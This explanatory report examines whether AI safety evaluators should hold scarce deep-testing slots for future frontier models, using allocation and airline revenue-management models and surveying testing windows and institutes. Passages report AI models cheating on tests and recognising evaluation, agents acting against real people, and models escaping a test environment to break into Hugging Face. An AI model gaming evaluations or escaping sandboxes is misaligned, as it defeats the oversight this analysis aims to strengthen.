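# Whether to Reserve Scarce AI Safety Testing for Future Models

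## What does it mean to reserve safety-testing capacity?

Developers test a new AI model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before releasing it, and they often let outside specialists or government institutes test it too. The most thorough tests take skilled people, computing power and time, so a testing team cannot examine every model in depth. Reserving capacity means not testing a model that is ready now so that the team can test a later, more important one.

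Suppose a team of evaluators has room for one more thorough test. A developer has a modest update to an existing model ready today and may release a much stronger model next month, though nobody outside the company can be sure. If the team tests the update, it will have no capacity left for the stronger model. If it reserves the test for the stronger model and that model is delayed until next year, the team will have sat idle while the update went out with less scrutiny than it could have had. Airlines face a similar choice when they decide whether to sell a cheap seat to a holidaymaker in March or hold it for a business traveller who may want it at full fare in June. Mathematicians have studied such choices for decades and have proved how well a good rule can perform, but it is much less clear that their results apply to AI testing.

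### Tests and testers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. They can happen before or after deployment, but the scheduling problem concerns only those done before. Many are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and look for ways to make the model misbehave, for instance with a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets past its safety restrictions. Unlike a fixed benchmark, a red team can adapt its attacks to the system being tested, but it may need special access to the model. A clean result is limited evidence of safety because bugs often escape detection, particularly when red teams have little access or few resources, according to the *International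 AI Safety Report 2026*. This is a reason to test models in depth, but the capacity to do so is scarce.

The unit of capacity is the evaluation slot, which is the staff time, computing power and model access needed for one deep safety test of one model. In a deep test, experts attack and probe the model. A light test is a quick, mostly automated check that uses too few resources to count. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which one employee of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The pilot tested a company's internal safeguards rather than a single model, but it used the kind of resources that a slot represents. The paper also notes that such work may slow or displace other work for both the evaluator and the developer.

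Developers do much of the testing themselves and report it in a "system card", a document that accompanies a model. They also bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside teams assessed GPT-5 for risks in areas including long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. Separately from red-teaming, OpenAI has subject experts try realistic tasks from their own field and rate how much the model helps, rather than try to break a particular safeguard. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Governments also have testers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking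 powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House settled a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026.

Most outside testing depends on the developer's consent. OpenAI's safety framework promises third-party evaluation "when available and feasible". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote in September that AISI would reportedly not get access to new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month. An outside team can therefore allocate its slots only among the models that developers choose to offer. Developers may also limit the access they give. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*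 (2026). In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some evaluators said that their testing window, the time between first access and the deadline for findings, had shrunk from weeks to days.

The modest update and the major model both have real counterparts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, describes an upgrade that "does not advance our capability frontier" compared with the company's stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, likewise places that model no higher overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already generally available. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are examples of major models. Anthropic reported that they had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released, and METR tested them externally. The lesser updates still deserved some scrutiny. Anthropic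 judged the alignment risk of Sonnet 5, roughly the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions, to be very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In the worked examples, testing a routine release in depth is therefore worth 1, and testing a major release is worth 4. These invented numbers represent how much good a deep test would do, for example by exposing a dangerous flaw in time to fix it.

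### The allocation model

The mathematical problem is called online resource allocation, where "online" means that each decision must be made before later requests are visible. *Dynamic Resource Allocation* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2022) begins with a simple version about hiring. A manager may hire B people out of T candidates, who arrive one by one. The manager sees how able each candidate is and must hire or reject them on the spot. In safety testing, the candidates are models and the posts are evaluation slots.

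At each step t, one model arrives, and testing it in depth has value v(t). The team sets x(t) to 1 if it uses a slot on the model and to 0 if it does not. The team has only B slots, so the x(t) can sum to at most B. Its aim is to maximize the sum of v(t) × x(t).

Decisions are final, as in *Online Resource Allocation with Stochastic Resource Consumption* (Jiang and Zhang, 2020), where the decision-maker sees a request's reward and must irrevocably accept or reject it before the next one appears. Each request in that paper also has a size, which would suit a case where one model needs two testing slots and another needs one.

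The team knows only the probabilities of different futures. These come from an arrival process, which is an assumed pattern of how many models will come, when, and how much each will matter. Besbes and colleagues assume that every request comes from the same known distribution. *Single-Sample and Robust Online Resource Allocation* (2025) lets the distribution differ from one request to the next, which fits the opening example better, since today's model is certain and next month's is not. A month in which no model arrives is treated as a request worth 0.

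A greedy policy gives a free slot to whatever model arrives. A reservation policy can turn a model away, even when a slot is free, to save the slot for a more important model later. The two are usually compared against the hindsight optimum, which is the best allocation that someone who knew every future arrival could have made. Jiang and Zhang call this person the prophet. When all slots are the same size, this optimum is easy to find because it consists of the B most valuable models.

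Suppose the team has one slot, the update is here today, and a major release comes next month with a probability of one half.

| Next month | Greedy policy | Reservation | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major release arrives | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Nothing arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average at even odds | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

Regret is the expected value lost compared with the hindsight optimum. In symbols, it is E[H] − E[V], where H is the prophet's total, V is the policy's total and E stands for the average over possible futures. At even odds the greedy policy has a regret of 1.5 and reservation a regret of 0.5. Even the better policy falls short of the prophet, who never leaves a slot empty by mistake. If the chance of a major release is only one in ten, the order flips: the hindsight optimum averages 1.3, the greedy policy still earns 1, and reservation earns 0.4. (With these values the two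 policies draw level at a chance of one in four.)

The competitive ratio is the share of the hindsight optimum that a policy is sure to reach in the worst case, regardless of the odds. For the greedy policy, the worst case is that the major release arrives and the team has 1 where it could have had 4, a ratio of one quarter. For reservation, the worst case is that nothing arrives, and the ratio is zero. So at even odds, reservation does better on regret but worse on the competitive ratio. Regret relies on the forecast, while the competitive ratio protects against a wrong one, so a team's choice between the two measures should depend on how far it trusts what it knows about coming releases.

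Two of the model's assumptions look doubtful for AI. The first is that the value of each request is known when it arrives. An evaluator has to guess it from a developer's description or a light test, and finding out how dangerous an AI model is may be the purpose of the deep test. The second is that capacity is known, when real slots can disappear. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of its tests took sustained action against real people. It could resume most evaluation activity only around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a team had saved a slot in those weeks for a future AI model, the slot might have been unusable when the model arrived.

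### Spending a slot and approving a release

In the theorems, to "accept" a request means to spend a resource on it. Accepting a model therefore means giving it a testing slot, and is not a judgment about whether the model is fit for release. A model may get a slot, do badly and never be released, or it may go on sale within the week without getting a slot.

In practice, an outside evaluator usually decides how to use its staff, and the developer decides whether to release the model. OpenAI, for example, describes third-party assessments as evidence that helps inform its deployment decisions. AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem that came to light. But AISI could not properly run the tests that would have verified the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI relied on its own red-teaming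 and released the model. The allocation model would count AISI's capacity as used on GPT-5.5, even though AISI had not vouched for the version that the public received.

When a model does not get a testing slot, its developer still wants to release it. The developer may release it after a light test, release it untested, or wait, and how attractive reservation is depends on which of these happens. Besbes and colleagues represent rejection as a "null action", which uses no capacity and earns nothing, and the request then plays no further part. That is reasonable for a traveller who does not get a cheap seat, but it leaves out what the developer does next.

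If a model that doesn't get a slot is released untested, the simple example needs no adjustment. The team loses the full value of 1 if it declines to test the update, and the full value of 4 if it has no slot left for the major release, so it should hold the slot when the chance of a major release is above one in four.

When a light test is available, the slot is worth only what a deep test adds to the light one. Suppose a light test delivers 80% of the benefit for the update, which closely resembles a model that testers already know, and 25% for the major release, which may do things that automated checks aren't designed to detect. The deep test then adds 0.2 for the update and 3 for the major release, so reserving the slot is the better choice if the chance of a major release is above one in fifteen. If the light test delivered half the benefit for both models, the threshold would stay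 at one in four. The threshold falls only if light tests work better on routine releases than on major ones. That seems likely, but it is an empirical question, and the percentages here are only illustrations.

If the update waits for a later slot, refusing to test it now may only delay it. Suppose a month's delay counts as a loss of 0.3 and the major release cannot wait. Next month, the update takes the slot if nothing better comes, and otherwise goes out untested. Reserving the slot is then worthwhile if the chance of a major release arriving is at least one in ten. But if the major release could wait as well, testing the update now would also lose less, since the team could test the stronger model as soon as another slot came free.

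Outside evaluators can rarely make a developer wait for testing. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and testers "have to stay on their good side". If a team told a developer to hold an update for a month, the developer would probably release it without the team's tests. A developer's own safety staff are better able to impose a delay if company rules let them, as is a government with legal powers. If an independent evaluator doesn't test an update, the developer will realistically release it either after its own tests, which may be light or thorough, or with very little testing.

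### An analogy that nobody has yet tested

No published work appears to apply these allocation theorems to the scheduling of AI evaluations. *Single-Sample and Robust Online Resource Allocation* lists online advertising, kidney exchange, ridesharing and refugee resettlement among the uses of the theory, but not AI testing. The closest work is *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), which allocates a limited number of attack attempts within a red-teaming exercise and does not cover how to choose which releases to red-team. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) estimates what staff, skills and access a public testing body would need, but does not address how to allocate that capacity over time.

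*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) calls for roughly this kind of work. It argues that economists' results on monitoring and testing could be applied to AI evaluation, but adds that evaluating AI may differ from other evaluation in ways that need separate study. The same caution applies to allocation theory. Its theorems are mathematically sound, but their link to safety testing is for now an analogy, and each assumption needs to be checked against how developers build and release models.

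## How scarce is testing capacity, and how is it shared out now?

In the allocation model, a team has B identical testing slots, which it can use today or keep for later. Real capacity consists of people, computing power, access and time, and a shortage of any one of them can stop a deep test. Some of these can be saved until next month, but others expire if nobody uses them. It therefore makes sense to check whether a team's capacity can be saved before considering whether to reserve it.

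### What can run short

The most obvious limit is expert hours. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe technical staff as AISI's most critical asset and warn the institute against overstretching them. Working hours can't be stored, so a tester's idle week in March adds no testing time in June. A manager can keep testers free for a more important model by turning down work that would still occupy them when that model arrives, but turning down work they would have finished by then doesn't make them any more available.

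A team can do some of the work before a model arrives by building tests in a quiet month, but tests go out of date. In July 2026 Amin Karbasi, the chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that there was "a crisis in benchmarking". Many leading models now score so highly on routine cyber tests that it is hard to measure what they can do. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, added that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them.

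Testers told Axios that benchmarks good enough to probe a model's security skills are becoming too expensive because larger tests use so much computing power. Evaluators who rent machines can save the money for a later model if their funder allows it, but those who own machines can't save unused hours.

Some test material also has to be bought. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find serious, unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws. Canal estimated that one flaw would cost $50,000 to $100,000 and expected to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

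Testers also need access to the model. They often share a single connection with a cap on requests, and they reach the cap too soon to run large evaluations before the deadline, according to Axios. Unused requests don't carry over to the next model, and neither do the days before a launch. If METR had skipped GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it would not have gained an extra week with GPT-5 that July.

Outside testing also takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that someone at the company has to set up the legal and technical safeguards for outside access. The company may have no staff with the right experience, or the staff who have it may be busy. The paper suggests standard terms, which would reduce negotiation, and a dedicated member of staff to coordinate each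 evaluation. A developer could keep its support staff free for a major release, but an evaluator has no say in that decision.

An outside scheduler can therefore save money and, within limits, staff. It cannot save requests, calendar days or the developer's help.

These limits also affect one another. Suppose, hypothetically, that a deep test takes 60 person-days of expert work and an evaluator employs six experts. If each works 250 days a year, the team has 1,500 person-days, enough on paper for 25 deep tests. Three of the experts can finish a test if the developer allows 20 business days, but if it allows only three, all six together can do just 18 person-days of work, less than a third of what the test needs. To finish in three days, the evaluator would need 20 experts, all free on the day the model arrived, and a connection that could serve them all at once.

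Even 20 experts might not manage it, because some of the work has to be done in sequence. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in them and run them again, and each of these steps depends on the one before. When testing windows are short, the number of people free in a given week matters more than the team's total capacity for the year. This is a reason to keep some people free, although in this example even a team of six with no other work would fall well short.

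Chan describes short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks as "downstream" of testers' reliance on developers' goodwill. If that is right, a larger budget would help an evaluator hire people and rent machines, but it wouldn't give the evaluator earlier access to a model.

### How long testers get

Developers and evaluators sometimes disclose how long a test took. The fullest public list is miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards and METR's reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected the results. The table below takes its figures from that list. The last column converts them to business days, counting five per week where the exact dates are missing.

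| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time for testing | Business days, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | 8 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
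| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | 5 or fewer |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US centre | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US centre | One week | 5 |
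| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio (biological risks) | 8 days | 6 |

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, dated July 2025, considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and most evaluation methods, as quoted by miclchen. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says that 20 business days are often necessary for "substantially novel systems". No test in the table reaches 20 business days.

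GPT-5's testing period came closest to the European figure. METR received a first version on July 10 and shared preliminary results on August 1, a span of 17 business days counting both dates. OpenAI released the model six days later. AISI had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the European figure.

The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier models, since OpenAI and Anthropic released six of them before the code existed. Also, not every release needs the full period. A modest update that resembles a model the testers already know might need much less, and AEF-1's wording allows for this. But Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were not obviously minor updates, and their testers had about a week or less.

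The table doesn't show a steady decline in the length of testing windows, although some testers told Axios they were getting shorter. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. The clearest sign of a decline is in AISI's work on Anthropic's larger models. AISI had eight days with Opus 4.5 and, within three months, three working days with Opus 4.6, but the US centre had a week with each. Before 2024 the published periods look much longer. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4, but that was the length of the whole programme, and individual experts may have had the model for a small part of it.

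The list may also be biased, because it covers only tests with a published duration, and developers may be more willing to publish a long one. As miclchen warns, access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of testing, because the evaluator has to report before the launch. Testers may also receive a different version of the model from the one the public gets.

The clearest case of too little testing time involves Apollo Research, an evaluator that has studied deception by AI agents. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and a second on January 26, and Anthropic launched the model on February 5. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo said the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment at that stage. Apollo has since indicated that it had less time than the dates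 suggest.

Apollo had Opus 4.6 and had begun to look at it, but lacked the time to build the experiments. In the allocation model, its decision would count as a rejection because a request arrived and did not get a slot, even though Apollo was not keeping its staff free for a better model. Holding a slot for Opus 4.6 would have helped only if Apollo could have used the slot beforehand to develop experiments for a model it had not yet seen. Apollo also used part of a slot without reaching a formal finding, whereas in the theorems a team always gets the value of a slot once it assigns it.

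### The British and American institutes

Governments could in principle supply what independent evaluators lack. Britain's institute is by far the better equipped of the two main government institutes. In February 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it had about two dozen researchers. Now the AI Security Institute (AISI), it lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing resources. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, nearly two years' funding at the earlier rate, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). AISI still pays less than private companies, so it may find it harder to add staff than computing power, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that it has recruited well and credit it with finding dozens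 of vulnerabilities before release.

AISI's weak point is that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and only new legislation could give it that power. For most of AISI's existence, this mattered little. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

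Three months later the arrangement broke down. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An American official explained that the developers were American companies and that the government wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. On September 22, as Kelly reported, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the models that AISI would reportedly not receive. AISI regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take access for granted.

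This was a shortage of access rather than staff. If AISI had turned down a lesser model in August so that it could test Claude Opus 5.5 before launch, it would have done neither test. Reserving capacity keeps a team from being too busy to test an important model, but it doesn't help if the developer or its government refuses access.

The American institute has the opposite problem. It is close to the developers but small and unsettled. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and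 the head of the centre's parent institute has since also served as its acting director. Other staff have left too.

CAISSI also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expect that closeness to the president will bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Losing three senior people from so small a staff would probably reduce the centre's testing for a while. Because it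 no longer publishes its results, outsiders cannot easily see which models it tests or how deeply.

### Who gets tested

The developer usually makes the first decision about what gets tested. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes two common arrangements, in which the developer either agrees to give an evaluator access or hires and pays one. In both, the developer largely controls what outsiders assess, who assesses it and what they may publish.

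Besides the greedy policy and reservation, an evaluator could follow a priority rule, testing the riskiest of the available models when it has a free slot.

Priority is easily mistaken for reservation, since both favour important models. The difference appears when models arrive one at a time. Suppose that a team has one slot, and that the two kinds of release are again worth 1 and 4. If both models arrive in the same week, a priority rule picks the major release and earns 4. If the routine release arrives in March and the major one in April, the team in March has only one model to rank. It tests that model and earns 1, exactly as a greedy team would. A priority rule therefore solves the scheduling problem only when releases bunch together. (Bunching does happen: the three models of September 22 came out on the same day.)

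In its first months, Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024) published a rule for choosing which models to test, saying it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. It estimated how likely models were to have harmful capabilities, using measures such as the computing power used to train them, and also considered how widely accessible they would be. It hoped to replace these rough measures with more rigorous estimates. It first tested each chosen model with automated question sets, which were broad but shallow, and used the results to decide where its human red-teamers should look.

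That statement is now almost three years old, and AISI does not appear to have published a newer rule. Between late September 2025 and early February 2026, it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so it was not waiting for a single big release. Either a greedy team or one that ranked all three models as high-risk might have done the same. We would need to know which models AISI turned down, if any, to tell which approach it took.

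The developers' own safety frameworks commit them to less. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, quote the three leading companies' commitments on outside evaluation. Anthropic's policy is that its evaluations will be "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". Google DeepMind also includes external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's promise depends on what is available and feasible. None of these commitments specifies a minimum number of days for outside testing, or an event, such as a certain jump in capability, after which the company must call in an outside team. In practice, outside evaluators take whatever the developer offers when the developer offers it, which is close to a greedy rule. The developer may well be ranking its models by risk, but these promises do not require it to.

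In their paper on access, Charnock and colleagues propose a more explicit scheme, with three levels of access that could rise with the importance of the release. For a minor update, evaluators might only send requests to the model and read its answers, with little background information. For a large jump in capability, they would also see some of the model's internal workings. For a step change, they would have full access to those workings and could retrain the model. This scheme also sets priority by risk, but it decides how deeply a model is tested rather than whether it is tested. It would save the developer's staff time on routine releases. But it sets no time aside for later models, so an evaluator who starts a month of testing on a large jump would still be busy if a step change arrived a week later.

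### Thirty days for the American government

In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. The order told several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models and to set the threshold score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models qualify. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order specifies that these provisions do not authorize compulsory licensing or approval.

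An earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, so a developer that granted the full period would meet the European guidance. But the European guidance sets a minimum while the order sets only a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still comply with the order. The government may also have longer before general release, because the period ends when trusted partners receive the model, rather than when the public does.

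Outsiders know little about how the rule works in practice. By September 10 the White House had not published the framework it settled in August (CBS News, 2026). The order does not publicly define a covered frontier model, and the National Security Agency both sets the standard and judges which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that this leaves no outside expert able to catch mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on the developers for money, check the assessments.

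Unlike a simple ranking, the threshold rules out models that score below it, so the government does not ask for them even if its testers are idle. Some staff may then be free when a stronger model comes along, as they would be under reservation, but that seems to be a side effect. A team that was deliberately saving capacity would raise the threshold when few testers were free and a major release seemed close, and lower it when testers would otherwise be idle. The order does not tie the threshold to the number of free testers or to a forecast of releases. It is a priority rule with a cut-off, and it covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous in some other way could fall below it.

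### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators share out capacity by company. They work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access to systems, documents and staff similar to an employee's. METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 was the first such assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after the company's models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the small team could not query the model involved and had so much material that it had to hand a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

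In September 2026 the chief executives of both companies committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. They add that disputes over what evaluators may publish have already put the evaluators' independence in doubt. The paper on embedded assessments recommends that such work be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents.

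A continuous team is the current arrangement closest to reserving testing capacity for future models. Its access and legal terms are already agreed when the developer finishes its next model, so it does not have to wait for an invitation. The team could also start while the model is still being trained, which could greatly ease the calendar problem. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, has argued for earlier testing for a different reason. In a post that Axios quoted, Hobbhahn wrote that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, so public release is no longer the most important barrier.

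An embedded team can stay ready for the next release without sitting idle. Between releases it examines the developer's monitoring and security, which may be more valuable than one more test of a model. Embedding allows deeper testing and an earlier start, but it ties the team to one company. Suppose that two companies each host a team that can do one deep test a month. If one company launches two major models in the same month and the other launches none, the teams test only one major model, for a total value of 4. If the same people could move freely between companies, they would test both, for a total value of 8.

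Some new rules require audits on a fixed schedule. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the state's requirements on catastrophic risk, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. An auditor with such a contract knows months ahead when its staff will be busy, which makes planning easier but doesn't keep anyone free for unexpected work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular deep assessments of slow-moving matters such as a company's governance, along with reviews whenever there is a new release or a serious incident. An auditor that promised to respond to such events would have to keep some staff available, which could amount to reserving capacity. The paper's main answer to scarcity, however, is to increase the number of auditors quickly.

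### Is anyone holding slots empty?

The table sets out the rules now in use. It classifies them by what they would do with a free slot.

| Rule | What decides | Type |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's 2024 statement | Estimated risk, judged partly by training compute | Priority by risk |
| Outside testing under developers' frameworks | What the developer finds appropriate or feasible | Greedy, from the evaluator's side |
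| Executive Order 14409 | A classified threshold for hacking ability | Priority by risk, with a cut-off |
| Embedded evaluators | Which company hosts the team | Greedy within one company |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | The calendar | Booked in advance, for a company rather than a model |

None of these is a true case of reserving tests for future models. No developer, independent evaluator or government institute is publicly known to have declined to test a model so that it could save the slot for a later one. Apollo's stated reason for its decision on Opus 4.6 was the time the experiments would take, not a need to save capacity for a later model.

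Some testing organizations may hold back capacity for future models without saying so. The British institute said in 2024 that it keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and it would probably keep any deliberate gaps in its schedule private too. Managers also often leave some slack without calling it a policy. If METR's managers once declined a small job because they had heard a large one was coming, there would probably be no public record of it.

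Formal reservation might also be rare for practical reasons. An institute that has just received £120 million would find it awkward to explain why its testers were waiting for a model that might not come. An independent evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill also risks losing access to later models if it turns one down. For example, a company whose update is refused in March may not offer its major release in April. The standard allocation model leaves out this risk, because in it a rejected request has no effect on later ones.

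## When should a slot be held back for a later model?

Airlines have held seats back for later, higher-paying passengers since the 1970s. Early in that decade BOAC, now British Airways, began selling cheaper "earlybird" tickets to passengers who booked at least 21 days before departure, as McGill and van Ryzin recount in *Revenue Management* (1999). These tickets could fill seats that would otherwise have been empty, but BOAC had to decide how many seats to keep for full-fare passengers, who tended to book late.

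Ken Littlewood, who worked for the airline, presented a solution in October 1972. In *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* (reprinted in 2005), he proposed that an airline should maximize a flight's revenue rather than its number of passengers. The allocation model similarly aims to maximize the value of tests.

### The value of one more slot

Littlewood's rule covers two classes of request and assumes that all the less valuable ones arrive first. Here, that means every routine release comes before any major one. Gallego and Topaloglu (2019) point out in *Single Resource Revenue Management with Independent Demands* that this is the worst possible order. If the major releases came first, the team could test them all and give any remaining slots to routine releases.

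Suppose that a routine release arrives when the team has b slots left, and let D be the number of major releases still to come. Testing the routine release earns 1 for certain. Keeping the slot earns 4, but only if a major release turns out to need it. The team's other b − 1 slots can serve the first b − 1 major releases, so the extra slot makes a difference only if at least b of them arrive. Keeping it is therefore worth 4 × P(D ≥ b) on average, where P stands for probability. The team should test the routine release if

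1 ≥ 4 × P(D ≥ b).

If the releases have other values, the routine release's value replaces the 1 and the major release's value replaces the 4. With one slot left, the rule gives the one-in-four threshold from the opening example.

Van Ryzin and Talluri (2005) derive the rule the same way in *An Introduction to Revenue Management*. They call the right-hand side the displacement cost, or opportunity cost, which is the future value the team can expect to lose by using a slot now.

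The more slots a team has, the less likely it is that major releases will need all of them. So the team can test routine releases until the number of slots left falls to the protection level, and then refuse any more routine releases. The protection level is the largest number y for which P(D ≥ y) is greater than one quarter, the ratio of the two values. According to *Single-Leg Revenue Management with Advice* (2022), airlines prefer this kind of policy for managing the seats on a single flight.

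### An example with six slots

Suppose a team has six slots for the year, and enough routine releases come early to fill them all. Major releases come later. The team expects two on average, but the number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. There is a 14% chance that no major release comes and a 14% chance that four or more do.

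| Slots protected | Chance that at least this many major releases come | Value of keeping the last of these slots | Expected total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | – | – | 6.0 |
| 1 | 86% | 3.46 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 59% | 2.38 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 32% | 1.29 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.57 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| 6 | 2% | 0.07 | 8.0 |

When the first routine release arrives, the team has six slots. It should test the release, because there is only a 2% chance that six major releases will come, so keeping the sixth slot is worth just 0.07. It should also test the next two, since keeping the fifth slot is worth 0.21 and the fourth 0.57. But keeping the third slot is worth 1.29, more than a routine test is worth. The protection level is therefore three, and the team should test no more routine releases.

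The last column shows the total value of both kinds of test. A team that protects three slots gets a value of 3 from routine releases. It expects 4 × (0.865 + 0.594 + 0.323), or about 7.1, from major releases, for a total of 10.1.

Most of the gain comes from the first slots that the team protects. Compared with protecting three slots, protecting two lowers the total by only about 3% and protecting four by about 4%, while the greedy policy lowers it by about 41%. If this forecast is roughly right, a team can do much better than the greedy policy without calculating the reserve very precisely.

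The best policy usually leaves at least one protected slot unused, because fewer than three major releases arrive about two times in three. Judging the policy by its empty slots would therefore usually make it look like a failure even when it had worked. A single major release is enough to put the team ahead, with a total of 7 against the greedy team's 6. The greedy team does better only if no major release arrives, by 6 to 3.

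The policy doesn't guarantee a test for every major release either. There is a 14% chance that a fourth major release arrives when no slot is left. To cut that risk to 5%, the team would have to hold back a fourth slot, which would more often be better used on a routine release.

### What makes the reserve larger or smaller

The protection level rises slowly as the value of a major release increases relative to a routine one. With an average of two major releases, the levels are as follows.

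| Value of a major release (routine = 1) | Slots to protect |
|---|---|
| 1.7 to 3.1 | 2 |
| 3.1 to 7 | 3 |
| 7 to 19 | 4 |
| 19 to 60 | 5 |
| 60 to 220 | 6 |

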